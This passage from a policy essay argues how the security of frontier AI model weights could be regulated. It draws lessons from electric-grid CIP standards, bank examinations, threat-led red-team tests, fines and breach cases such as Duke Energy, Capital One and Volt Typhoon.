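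Flexible rules are less of a problem for AI than for most industries. They are hard on small companies without security staff, and small medical practices have struggled to write the risk assessments that US health privacy law requires. Frontier labs have large security teams and could write such plans easily. There are also few enough labs for a regulator to study each one closely, which would be impossible with more than a million health care companies. The shortage would be of government staff who can tell whether a well-written plan is also a good one.

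For privileged access to weights, it is probably best to make the outcome the legal duty and publish the prescriptive rule as one accepted way to meet it. A lab could follow the published rule if it wanted certainty, or use a better method if it proved that the method worked. The EU's code already allows this kind of substitution. The duty would cover models according to their tier.

### How written rules fall behind

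Rules can be out of date whether industry or government drafts them. In its 2019 report, GAO also found that the grid standards did not fully address the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the leading federal guidance on protecting critical infrastructure. The framework is voluntary, so the law required less of utilities than the government recommended to everyone. Many utilities may have followed the guidance anyway, and FERC agreed to consider changes. Still, the gap is consistent with the CIP-015 vote, in which companies that had to pay for a rule voted for a narrower one.

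The federal program for chemical plants had the opposite design. The Department of Homeland Security wrote 18 outcome-based standards, and each high-risk plant drew up a plan to meet them. According to Mitch and colleagues, GAO reported in 2020 that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. Some plants no longer found it relevant. Broad outcomes such as "deter theft" can stay valid for decades, but companies rely on guidance to know what regulators will accept, and that guidance goes out of date as quickly as a checklist. The guidance for outcome-based rules therefore needs regular revision too, even if the legal text never changes.

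PCI DSS has changed more often than any of the government rules here, which suggests that a small body with a single subject can keep up better. The body that writes it also has advantages over a regulator, because its founders share a commercial interest in preventing fraud and it doesn't have to follow the public procedures that slow down an agency.

### Which rules for weights would last

FERC ordered the monitoring standard in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4. The standard will first bind a utility in October 2028. At the same pace, a rule ordered in December 2026 would first bind labs in August 2032. In early 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos within a few months, so several generations of models would appear before such a rule took effect.

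The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since more than half of the grid's delay is installation time. NERC can also move faster when FERC has already settled what a standard should cover. The extension of CIP-015 took about 14 months from FERC's order to its approval. Even so, 14 months is a long time for a lab. It is also uncertain how much faster labs could comply, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to prepare.

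Requirements would last longer if they depended on facts that change slowly. A lab will always need to know where every copy of its weights is and who or what can read each one. Keeping the number of copies small will help whatever software the attackers use. A duty to make any theft over the network take at least two years would also last, because a lab whose next model is half the size would have to halve the permitted flow of data. A rule that no single failure may expose the weights would last too, whichever kind of failure is most common that year.

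Other requirements would age quickly, including password rules, lists of approved products, and thresholds based on the computing power used for training, since better techniques produce the same capability with less of it. Descriptions of attackers can also become misleading, and RAND's 2024 estimates of what criminals can do may already be. Even Anthropic dropped its list of future controls as too rigid, though it could change the list at any time, and a legislature would find revision much harder.

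A law could therefore set out the lasting duties and leave the details that will go out of date to an agency, which would have to review them every year or even every six months. The EU's DORA similarly sets out the main duties and leaves regulators to draft the technical standards. The chemical program shows why the review should be mandatory, because an agency that is merely allowed to update its guidance may not do so.

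Letting companies vote on security standards, as the electric grid industry does, would work badly for frontier AI. NERC's final ballot on the first monitoring standard drew 256 votes, but there are only five or six frontier labs, so a two-thirds rule would let two or three of them block any draft. An agency could consult lab engineers on the details without giving the labs a veto.

Even an annual review would be too slow for some dangers, such as a newly discovered flaw in the chips that every lab uses. Congress addressed a similar problem on the electric grid in 2015 by letting the energy secretary issue temporary emergency orders to utilities if the president declares a grid security emergency. With a comparable power over labs, the government could order them to disconnect a vulnerable system within days, while a permanent rule went through the ordinary process.

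## How compliance is checked and violations punished

A binding rule changes what a company does only if someone is likely to notice a violation and the consequences are worse for the company than complying. Grid regulators depend mostly on utilities to report their own failures, while bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The choice between self-reporting and on-site examination matters more for model weights than for either industry, because a lab could ignore a security rule for years without any outward sign.

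### From a violation to a settlement on the grid

Suppose a utility discovers it missed the deadline for installing a security patch. It reports this to one of the six regional organizations that enforce the standards on NERC's behalf. ReliabilityFirst, which covers much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, tells utilities to report any new violation immediately through an online system (*RF Compliance Program Update Letter*, 2026). Regional staff check the facts and rate the risk as minimal, moderate or serious. The utility fixes the problem and its cause, and the region closes the case in one of three main ways.

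| Route | Risk of the violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal | The region records the violation and its repair, with no fine |
| Find, fix and track | Minimal or moderate | Much the same, with no fine |
| Notice of penalty, in a short or full version | Usually moderate or serious | A settlement, often with a fine, which takes effect unless FERC decides to review it |

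Most cases end without a fine. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 863 possible violations across all its reliability standards in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier. Utilities found nearly 80% of them through their own controls. Fewer than 10% of the cases that the regions processed in that period posed a moderate or serious risk. The rest posed minimal risk, so probably more than 90% ended without a fine. NERC and FERC staff review a sample of the lighter cases every year to check that the regions aren't being too lenient.

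Utilities fix violations fairly quickly. Of the repairs they completed over five years, about 80% were done within six months of reporting the violation, though this excludes repairs that are still unfinished. The paperwork takes longer, but RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that the backlog shrank by nearly half in 2025.

Most violations are of security rules. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, while the most-violated standard on grid operations and planning accounted for 89. The three standards that utilities violate most often cover the security of individual systems, changes to their configuration, and staff training and access. NERC points out that these involve tasks utilities repeat constantly, so there are many chances to miss one. Of the 1,800 closed cases whose causes NERC has recorded, more than 40% resulted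 from weak preventive controls or from missing or poor procedures.

In the western region, self-reports of CIP violations have risen 50% in four years, especially for patching and physical security, according to the *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the region's enforcer. WECC lists stronger internal controls, new versions of the standards, and problems that affect several related companies at once as possible reasons. NERC treats a high number of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at catching their own mistakes, which is plausible, but the number can also rise because security is getting worse. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and it excludes violations that utilities failed to notice.

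Audits are supposed to catch violations. Regional entities audit utilities on a schedule and can also carry out spot checks, but a utility receives a first notice 270 days before an audit and a formal letter 90 days before. This gives it time to gather evidence and to fix problems before the auditors arrive. FERC staff run separate audits. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* reports that in the latest ones, most of the procedures FERC examined met the standards, but some possible violations and security risks remained.

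Self-reporting would work for some rules on weights. A lab can see from its records that it reviewed access a month late. It is much less likely to discover that a researcher left a checkpoint on an unregistered server, and nine months' notice of an inspection would leave plenty of time to delete the checkpoint.

### The Duke Energy fine

On 25 January 2019, NERC sent FERC a settlement in which an unnamed utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards. The previous record penalty for security violations was $2.7 million, according to Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*.

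Many of the failures were mundane. The law firm Reed Smith (2019) lists an inaccurate inventory of computer systems, changes that bypassed the company's own procedures, and missed annual training. According to CIO Dive, the violations ran from 2015 to 2018, and the company had reported most of them itself. NERC blamed poor management oversight as well as weak processes. It rated only 13 of the 127 violations as serious on their own but concluded that all 127 together "posed a serious risk" to the grid. It is unclear whether hackers ever exploited them.

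A week later, *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified the utility as Duke Energy, citing industry sources. Duke had revenue of about $24.5 billion in 2018, so the record fine equaled less than four hours of revenue. It was also far below the legal maximum, which Congress set at $1 million per violation per day, before adjustment for inflation. If each violation had lasted only one day, the maximum would have been $127 million.

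Regulators show this restraint because they rely on companies to report their own violations, and companies will stop looking for violations if they are punished too harshly for reporting them. But light penalties also make poor security cheap for a large company. Regulators can be stricter only if they have another way to find violations.

#### Whether to name violators

NERC had long withheld the names of companies that broke the CIP standards. In August 2019, after the Duke case, FERC and NERC staff proposed publishing each violator's name, the standards it broke and the size of its fine, while keeping the technical details secret. Utility trade groups objected that transparency "can benefit malicious actors". The staff came to agree, Utility Dive reports. In 2020 they decided to keep the filings fully confidential, and NERC stopped publishing even redacted versions.

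Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner, had sued FERC for the names under the Freedom of Information Act. More than four years later, FERC was still asking the court to rule in its favor without a trial (*Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2024).

The utilities' case for secrecy is reasonable while a weakness remains open, because naming the company and describing the flaw would show an attacker where to start. Once the company has fixed the flaw, its name alone is of little use to an attacker, but customers, investors and legislators could use it to judge both the company and its regulator. Secrecy also prevents damage to the company's reputation, which might have hurt a company the size of Duke more than the fine.

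A fined frontier lab could hardly stay anonymous. Reporters identified Duke within a week from among hundreds of utilities, and there are far fewer leading labs. A regulator of weight security could publish the lab's name and the fine once the lab had fixed the weakness, and keep the technical findings confidential.

### Examiners inside the bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones all year. They read internal audit reports, question managers and follow problems from one quarter to the next. When they find a significant weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential demand that the bank fix it and tell its board. Examiners close the matter only after the bank shows them that it has fixed the weakness.

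If that fails, or the problem is serious enough, the regulator can issue a public order to stop an unsafe practice or fine the bank. Before adjustment for inflation, the maximum fine is $25,000 a day for certain reckless conduct, and $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is lower, for the worst knowing misconduct. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which would usually put it out of business.

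Confidential bank supervision lets regulators act before anyone has been harmed, and banks can be frank because their answers stay private. But outsiders cannot see when a bank is ignoring its examiners. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

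#### A narrower standard since November 2026

Two of the three main federal bank regulators have since limited what examiners can demand. Under the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice counts as unsafe only if it departs from prudent standards and is likely to materially harm the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund, or has already materially harmed the bank. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention at a lower likelihood of the same kind of harm. Anything less becomes a "supervisory observation", which the bank does not have to act on. In *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects most findings to fall into this group. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, and the Federal Reserve has adopted similar standards through guidance.

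Supporters of the change told the regulators that examiners were taking up too much of banks' time with paperwork and were in effect making rules in private, one bank at a time. Opponents replied that weak procedures are often an early sign of trouble, and that written rules had failed to keep up with banks before the 2008 crisis. The regulators sided with the supporters, citing the 2023 bank failures as a reason to concentrate on financial risk.

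A security weakness can still meet the new test, but only if it could harm the bank's finances, for example because a breach would lead to lawsuits or cause customers to withdraw their deposits. That would be the wrong test for weights, because much of the harm from a theft could fall on people outside the lab. An examiner who had to show financial harm to the lab would have to overlook some of the most dangerous weaknesses.

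The new rule also lets examiners issue a formal demand over any violation of banking law without showing financial harm, although the regulators intend to use this power only for substantive violations. Similarly, if Congress passed a law with specific duties for securing model weights, an examiner could act on a breach without predicting what it would cost the lab. The 2026 proposal to put federal examiners inside frontier labs would therefore be stronger if it included such duties. Otherwise, the examiners' authority could shrink with a change of leadership, as it just has in banking.

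### What examiners missed at Capital One

In 2019, a hacker copied data on 106 million of Capital One's credit card customers and applicants from servers the bank rented in Amazon's cloud. The bank learned of the theft about four months later, when an outside security researcher emailed a tip.

The OCC fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020 after finding that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving important systems to the cloud and had then been slow to correct the problems (OCC, 2020). Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) reports that the failure dated from 2015 and that the bank's internal auditors missed "numerous weaknesses". The OCC gave the bank some credit for notifying customers and making repairs. It also ordered changes to the bank's security, and the Federal Reserve issued a parallel order to the parent company.

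Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the fine as the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach. The fine came to about 75 cents for each person affected and 1.5% of the bank's 2019 profit. The OCC's order may have mattered more, since the bank had to satisfy the OCC that it had improved before the order was lifted in 2022.

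The timing of Capital One's penalty is less encouraging. Examiners supervised the bank continuously, yet the public penalty came five years after the original failure and only after a theft. Examiners may have raised the weaknesses privately, but outsiders cannot know. A penalty that late would do less good for model weights, because a lab whose best model had already been stolen could protect only the next one.

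### New York's penalties

New York's Department of Financial Services has fined more companies for poor security than any federal bank regulator has. It began collecting penalties under Part 500 in 2021, and most of the penalties it announced through 2025 for security alone were between $1 million and $5 million. OneMain, a consumer lender, paid $4.25 million in 2023, and PayPal paid $2 million in January 2025. First American, a title insurer, paid $1 million after a flaw in its website left hundreds of millions of documents open to anyone with a link. The larger settlements, such as Robinhood's $30 million in 2022, also covered failures to prevent money laundering.

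Examinations can uncover breaches that companies don't report, as the first settlement shows. In 2019, an intruder got into the email of an employee at Residential Mortgage Services, a lender. The company did not report the breach, and it certified to the department that it was following the rules. Examiners found evidence of the breach during a routine visit in 2020, and the company paid $1.5 million to settle.

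Part 500 requires companies to certify each year that they comply, and several of the department's cases have involved certificates that turned out to be wrong. Since 2023, a company that does not comply can instead file an acknowledgment with a timetable for repairs. The chief executive and the security chief both have to sign.

### Hiring someone to break in

An examiner reviews records and asks questions. A threat-led test finds out whether a skilled attacker could actually get through. The Bank of England introduced the first such program for banks, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with a common framework called TIBER-EU. DORA has since made tests of this kind compulsory for the most important financial companies in the EU, normally at least every three years. The programs differ in detail but follow the same steps:

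1. The company and its regulator choose the services whose failure would do the most harm, and the systems that support them. Only a handful of people at the company know about the test.
2. A threat intelligence firm studies which real groups would want to attack the company and how they work. It writes scenarios based on them.
3. A team of hired attackers, known as a red team, follows those scenarios against the company's live systems, while the company's defenders believe they are facing ordinary activity. Under DORA, this phase lasts at least 12 weeks. If the attackers get stuck, the few people in on the secret can give them a little help, so that the test also covers what lies behind the first barrier.
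4. The defenders learn about the test. Both sides go through the attack together to see what the defenders missed, and the company agrees on a plan for repairs with the regulator.

The tests are not graded pass or fail. The Bank of England publishes summaries of what they find across the industry, without naming companies. The same weaknesses come up year after year, including poorly protected passwords, accounts with more access than they need, unpatched or misconfigured systems, monitoring that is slow to notice an intruder, and staff who fall for deception. All of these companies were already under some of the strictest security rules in any industry and had presumably passed many audits. Because the summaries contain few numbers, they do not show whether banks are improving.

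To test how well weights are protected, the lab could place a dummy file, as large as the real weights, in the same storage, and the red team would try to extract it. This would give the test a clear target, and the result would be hard to dispute and would not depend on interpreting a written standard. The test would be especially useful for an outcome-based rule, such as a duty to ensure that no single person can copy the weights.

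If hired testers can steal a model's weights, a state surely could too, but a failed attempt shows only that the lab can resist a weaker opponent. Testers have to stay within the law, so they can't blackmail an engineer or threaten someone's family abroad. They also have only months, while a state can spend years on one operation. Specialists from government agencies could narrow the gap between testers and a state.

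### When companies vouch for themselves

Asking companies to confirm their own compliance is the cheapest form of checking. Three bodies of evidence show how much it can miss.

US defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must follow security requirements from NIST. For years, the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to assess their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general sent auditors to test the controls on contractors' networks, and the auditors found deficiencies at nine companies. Some did not consistently use multifactor login or strong passwords, and some had not fixed known flaws. The inspector general did not choose the companies at random, so the result does not give a rate for the whole industry. But these were basic measures, of the kind RAND lists at SL1 and SL2, and the contractors had agreed to them to win the work. The Pentagon has since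 written rules that gradually replace many of these self-assessments with outside certification.

Health care companies did no better. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires them to assess the risks to patients' electronic records. In 2016 and 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services audited 166 providers and insurers and 41 of their contractors by asking them to send in documents. Only 14% of the providers and insurers it checked for risk assessments had substantially met the requirement. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the audit program had covered only 8 of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules, and none of the physical or technical protections.

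Outside checkers can certify organizations that break the rules. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires many online shops to have an approved company scan their websites for weaknesses. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao built a shopping site with 35 known vulnerabilities that they could switch on and off, then paid six services to scan it. None fully followed the official scanning guidelines, and the researchers obtained certificates while the site still had major vulnerabilities. They then ran their own simple scanner on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from compliant status.

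The scanning services had little reason to be strict, because each shop chooses and pays its own service, and a shop that fails can go to a competitor. Frontier labs would have even more power over their auditors, since an auditor with so few possible clients can't easily risk losing one. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors to labs and paying them from a fee on all labs. It could also test the auditors as the researchers tested the scanning services, by planting weaknesses to see whether they are found.

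Frontier labs have far better security teams than a small clinic or an online shop, so these failure rates are weak evidence of how often a lab would assess itself incorrectly. But labs have a similar incentive. American laws on frontier AI resemble the arrangement that failed the Pentagon, because they rely on published frameworks that no official has to inspect.

### How large a fine would have to be

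A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the saving is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a lab would save $300 million by falling short of a weight security standard and has a one-in-five chance of being caught and fined. To deter the lab, the fine has to exceed $1.5 billion ($300 million divided by 0.2). These figures are invented, but $300 million is modest compared with the cost of serious protection against attacks by a state.

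| Rule | Highest fine | What a fine of 1.5 billion would take |
|---|---|---|
| Grid standards | About $1.6 million per violation per day | One violation lasting about two years and seven months |
| New York banking law | $75,000 per day for a knowing and willful violation | One violation lasting 55 years |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1,500 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, for a large company | Turnover of €50 billion |

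Only the maximum fines under the grid and EU rules could plausibly reach the necessary level, and grid regulators have never imposed a fine close to their maximum. At the same one-in-five odds, a fine the size of Duke's would deter violations that save a company up to $2 million. SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation would deter only those that save up to $200,000, which is less than the salary of one security engineer at a frontier lab.

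This calculation leaves out the cost of repair. A lab that is caught usually has to fix the problem as well as pay the fine, so it loses the saving. If the repair costs the full $300 million, the fine only has to exceed $1.2 billion.

Raising the chance of detection makes a much larger difference. Suppose on-site examiners and regular test attacks raise the chance of being caught from one in five to four in five. A lab that skipped the required security would then usually be caught and have to pay for it anyway, so a fine of just over $75 million, slightly less than Capital One paid, would be enough to deter it. Without any inspections, a violation might come to light only if someone stole the weights and the lab noticed. If the chance of a theft is 40% and the lab would detect one theft in four, the chance of being caught is only 10%, and the fine has to exceed $2.7 billion.

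Spending more on inspection therefore improves compliance more than raising the maximum fine does, at least over this range. Inspection also finds weaknesses while the weights are still secret. Real managers don't calculate this neatly. They may fear a public scandal more than the fine, or assume that they will never be caught. A saving this year also looks larger to them than a fine in four years, after several generations of models.

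### Penalties other than fines

For a lab in a race, the main gain from skipping security may be time, which a suspension directly takes away. If a lab gains three months by falling short and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the suspension would have to last 15 months to cancel the expected gain. No government is likely to stop a leading American lab for that long while Chinese competitors carry on. If the chance of being caught were four in five, a suspension of a little under four months would be enough.

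Regulators seldom use their harshest powers on companies that the country depends on. Ending deposit insurance for a very large bank could set off a crisis, and its managers know that. Taking a widely used model offline would similarly harm hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. It would also do little to secure the weights, which would remain on the same servers.

A narrower restriction is a more credible threat. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it repaired its management controls. Customers kept their accounts, but the bank could not expand with its competitors, and the cap on its size stayed in place until June 2025. A regulator could similarly forbid a lab to start training runs above a certain size, or to copy the weights to any new site, until it had fixed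 its security. The lab could keep serving its customers but would lose ground to rivals, which is the outcome it was trying to avoid.

American labs do not need a license to train a model, so regulators have none to revoke. The strictest regulatory model that Mitch and colleagues describe comes close to creating one, since developers would need approval for their security plans. Under their federal procurement model, the penalty is milder, and a lab that fell short would lose its authorization to sell to the government. This penalty is easier to impose, but it gives the government no leverage over a lab that can do without federal customers.

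Regulators can also punish individuals. The OCC and FDIC kept the older, broader standard for bank directors and officers when they narrowed the definition of unsafe practices. Britain goes further by requiring banks to name the senior manager responsible for each important area. After a computer migration locked many TSB customers out of their accounts in 2018, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure a supplier was ready. The bank's own fine was much larger, at £48.65 million, but an executive cannot pass a penalty on to shareholders as easily as a bank can, and it stays on his record when he changes jobs.

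Personal penalties could backfire if they fell on security chiefs whenever a breach occurred. Good candidates might refuse the job, and those who took it would have a reason to avoid looking for problems or recording their concerns. An attack by a top intelligence service could also succeed against a competent team. Punishing false statements, such as a certificate the signer knew to be wrong, and decisions to hide a theft would be safer. A security chief who had warned the board in writing would then have a defense that executives who ignored the warning would lack.

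## Whether mandatory standards made the grid and finance safer

Inspections and fines can make a company follow a security rule, but the rule is worth its cost only if it prevents harm. A utility complies, for example, when it reviews its list of user accounts on time. Its security practice, meaning how well its defenses work from day to day, improves when it closes the accounts nobody needs. The harm avoided is the thefts and blackouts that would have happened without the rule, which nobody can count directly because they never took place.

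Regulators have plenty of data on compliance, and interviews and surveys provide some data on security practices, but data on harm is scarce. Mitch and colleagues compared the rules for the grid, payment cards and several other industries, but too little information was public for them to determine which approach gives the best security.

### Why cause is hard to show

Companies keep many intrusions secret and never notice others. A fall in reported incidents could mean that defenses have improved or that intruders have become better at hiding. When utilities begin monitoring their internal networks in 2028, they will probably find more intruders, so reported incidents may rise even as the grid becomes safer.

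Attackers also adapt. If banks improve their defenses, thieves may rob someone else, and the banks' losses will fall even though total losses do not.

The effect of the CIP standards is hard to isolate. Researchers would usually compare similar companies with and without a rule, but these standards became binding across the whole bulk power system at about the same time. Most of the utilities they don't cover are small local distributors with few security staff. If those utilities had more breaches, the cause could be their small budgets rather than the lack of regulation.

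A rule is not "performance-based" if nobody can measure the outcome, according to the title of Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation*. Test attacks on banks measure an outcome, but regulators publish too little about them for outsiders to compare banks' security before and after a new rule.

### What the standards changed at utilities

Official reviews of the CIP standards mostly do not measure harm, and neither FERC's audits nor GAO's 2019 review estimates how many attacks the standards have stopped. FERC's audits examine compliance. GAO compared the standards with federal guidance and questioned which power plants they covered. MeriTalk reported that NERC disagreed with GAO's findings.

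The first CIP standards show that a company can comply with security rules without being secure. They let each utility decide which of its facilities were critical. In April 2009, NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29% of the power plant owners and operators in a survey had identified at least one critical facility. A company that identified none could comply fully while doing almost nothing. NERC later replaced the companies' judgment with fixed criteria.

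Academic studies are more positive about the standards as they developed. Clark-Ginsberg (2019), in *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, summarized a study that found the standards had reduced many of the grid's cybersecurity risks but not all, and may at times have made some worse. Ellis, in *Regulating Cybersecurity*, asked whether the much-criticized standards might be a "secret success".

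People who work with the CIP standards generally think they help. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 professionals who had written, implemented or audited the standards and had an average of 15 years' experience. All 22 agreed that the standards give the industry a baseline of security. However, the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, and everyone they interviewed had built a career around the standards. Their agreement is good evidence that utilities take precautions they might otherwise skip, but it does not show how many attacks those precautions prevent.

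#### A survey that found smaller losses

The closest thing to a comparison of regulated and unregulated sites is a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, published in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025). It covered 330 people who work on the security of industrial systems, a fifth of them in energy. Some 58% of respondents had at least one facility under mandatory security rules, and 22% had suffered an incident in the past year. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as the others, but their financial losses and risks to physical safety were about 50% lower.

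That difference rests on very few cases. If all 330 organizations answered, the 22% that had an incident number about 73. Financial loss or compromised data followed in 13% of incidents, or roughly nine cases. If the regulated organizations suffered such losses half as often as the rest, they had about four of the nine cases and the others about five. One or two different answers could erase much of the gap. Regulated companies may also be larger and better prepared for reasons other than regulation.

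In a later article, *Drive Regulations into Response*, Christopher argues that the mandate itself does not protect anyone. He thinks losses fall at companies that turn the required documents into working tools, such as a network diagram that engineers consult during an emergency. Companies that prepare documents only for the auditor get "compliance theater". The survey gives this some support. Most organizations without a response plan for their industrial systems took up to a week to detect an incident, and annual practice could cut that to hours. But companies that rehearse their plans may detect incidents faster partly because they are better run in general.

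Even if the survey is right, the benefit it found is of limited use to a frontier lab. Regulated sites were better at limiting the damage after an intrusion, but a lab cannot undo a theft of weights. The number of incidents matters more to a lab, and it was about the same at regulated and unregulated sites.

### Volt Typhoon in Littleton

On a Friday in November 2023, a man who said he was from the FBI phoned a manager at the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. He said Chinese hackers had broken into the utility's network and asked the manager to click on a link sent to his personal email. The manager suspected a scam and still had doubts after checking with the local FBI office, according to the American Public Power Association, but federal agents arrived the following Monday.

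The hackers belonged to Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies say works for the Chinese state. The intrusion began in February 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. Miller (2025), in *Written Testimony of Patrick C. Miller*, told a congressional commission that the hackers went undetected for more than 300 days. They took information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would help an attacker choose targets. US agencies believe the group is preparing to sabotage American infrastructure in a crisis, such as a conflict over Taiwan. China denies involvement.

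The utility had ordinary weaknesses. An outside contractor had not installed a firewall patch, the utility did not regularly change important passwords, and anyone with an administrator's login could reach the entire network. Sensors on its industrial systems had been running for a month or two, but the utility learned of the break-in from the FBI. The sensors did help trace where the intruders had gone. Federal officials wanted to keep watching the hackers, so the network stayed exposed for about another month. Afterwards the utility rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help.

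Accounts differ on how far the hackers got. Miller testified that they infiltrated the systems that operate the utility's equipment. According to MITRE's summary of an article in the trade magazine *Dark Reading*, divisions within the network kept them out. Dragos, which supplied the sensors and hunted for the intruders, places their activity "close to" the systems that run the equipment. It also lists mixed office and industrial traffic on one network as one of the utility's problems. Dragos had the best view of the evidence, though it was writing to advertise its product. Its wording suggests that the hackers came near the controls but may not have reached them.

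#### Whether CIP covered the utility

The American Public Power Association reports that Littleton's utility owns no power plants and is not part of the bulk electric system. The CIP standards apply only to that system, so they almost certainly did not cover the network the hackers entered. The break-in is therefore better evidence of gaps in the standards' coverage than of how well they work.

The standards might have helped if they had applied in full. They require utilities to check for new security patches every 35 days at more important sites, and the flaw in Littleton's firewall was about a year old. But even if the utility had belonged to the bulk system, it was so small that it would probably have been in the lowest tier, which is exempt from the patching rule. Volt Typhoon also prefers to use the administrative tools already on a victim's computers rather than its own software, so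 its activity looks like routine work. The standard that requires utilities to watch for such behavior inside their networks is not yet in force.

Littleton was one of about 200 victims that the FBI had identified, but most of the names remain secret. If the government published how many of the victims were under mandatory standards, and how long the hackers stayed in each one's network, researchers could compare regulated and unregulated companies facing the same attacker.

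### What the absence of a blackout shows

No publicly known hacking attack has caused a blackout in the United States, but Russian hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine. In December 2015, they cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours, and a year later they caused a blackout in Kyiv.

The CIP standards may deserve some of the credit for this record. But a state may be able to cause a blackout and choose not to, since turning off American power would risk war. Miller, the first auditor with federal authority to enforce the CIP standards, describes China's approach as "access now, exploit later". The Record reports that US agencies found Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. A utility in that position would have no blackouts from hacking until the hackers chose to cause one.

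Other states have broken into energy companies too. In 2022, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against Russian intelligence officers over a campaign that had compromised the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. Nuclear plants follow some of the strictest security rules in any American industry, and they must keep the systems that run the reactor separate from their office computers. The published charges do not describe the hackers reaching those systems. That is modest evidence that isolation works, and isolation is one of the main protections RAND recommends for weights. But the hackers did get into the less protected business network, and a careless lab might leave a copy of its weights on a similar network.

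Attackers may have held back from disrupting the grid because a blackout would risk war, but that restraint would not protect an AI lab. A spy has no reason to wait for a crisis to steal model weights, because copying them quietly does not carry the same risk and they lose value as newer models appear.

### What finance can show

Finance has better data on harm, because people whose money or identities are stolen report it. From 2003 onward, American states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. The states did so at different times, which allows a natural comparison between states with and without such a law.

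*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, compared how the number of identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission changed between 2002 and 2009 in states with and without a disclosure law. The method accounts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

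The effect is small, but the study's design is stronger than anything available for the grid. Its main weakness is that many victims never report a theft or never learn how the thief got their data. The laws could work by shaming companies into better security or by warning customers to close their accounts. Only the first would help an AI lab, because a lab can't disable a model after it has been stolen.

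The laws also apply far beyond banking and only require companies to disclose breaches. Studies that isolate the effect of banks' security requirements are much harder to find, so the evidence on those requirements comes mainly from individual cases.

#### JPMorgan

In 2014, hackers stole contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses from JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. The bank was spending about $250 million a year on security. The hackers used an employee's stolen password to get into a server where the bank had failed to install two-factor login, and eventually reached more than 90 servers. The bank found no sign that they had taken money, account numbers or passwords.

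Federal examiners supervised JPMorgan continuously, and it had to follow the interagency security guidelines. But those flexible guidelines did not require two-factor login on every server, and the hackers got in through one forgotten server that lacked it. A specific rule might have helped, but only if someone had also checked that the bank's list of servers was complete. Money and supervision did not prevent a basic mistake at JPMorgan, or at Capital One five years later.

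Some investigators first suspected the Russian government, but prosecutors later charged a criminal group that wanted the addresses to promote stocks and profit from the rise in price. So the bank failed to stop criminals, despite having far more resources than most banks. The confusion is also a reason to be cautious about data that sorts breaches by attacker, because even a well-equipped victim may not know who broke in.

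#### Bangladesh Bank and SWIFT

In February 2016, hackers sent 35 false payment orders totalling $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, which kept an account there. The orders travelled over SWIFT, the network that banks worldwide use to send each other payment instructions. The hackers had taken over the Bangladeshi bank's computers that connected to SWIFT and altered the software there to hide the transfers. They had not broken into SWIFT's own central systems.

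The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. Of this, $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where a misspelled name raised suspicion and the bank got the money back. The other $81 million went to the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos. Chance helped stop the remaining orders. Reuters reported that the orders included the word "Jupiter", part of a bank branch's address. It was also the name of a company under US sanctions, and the match led to a closer check. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer who they said worked for his government.

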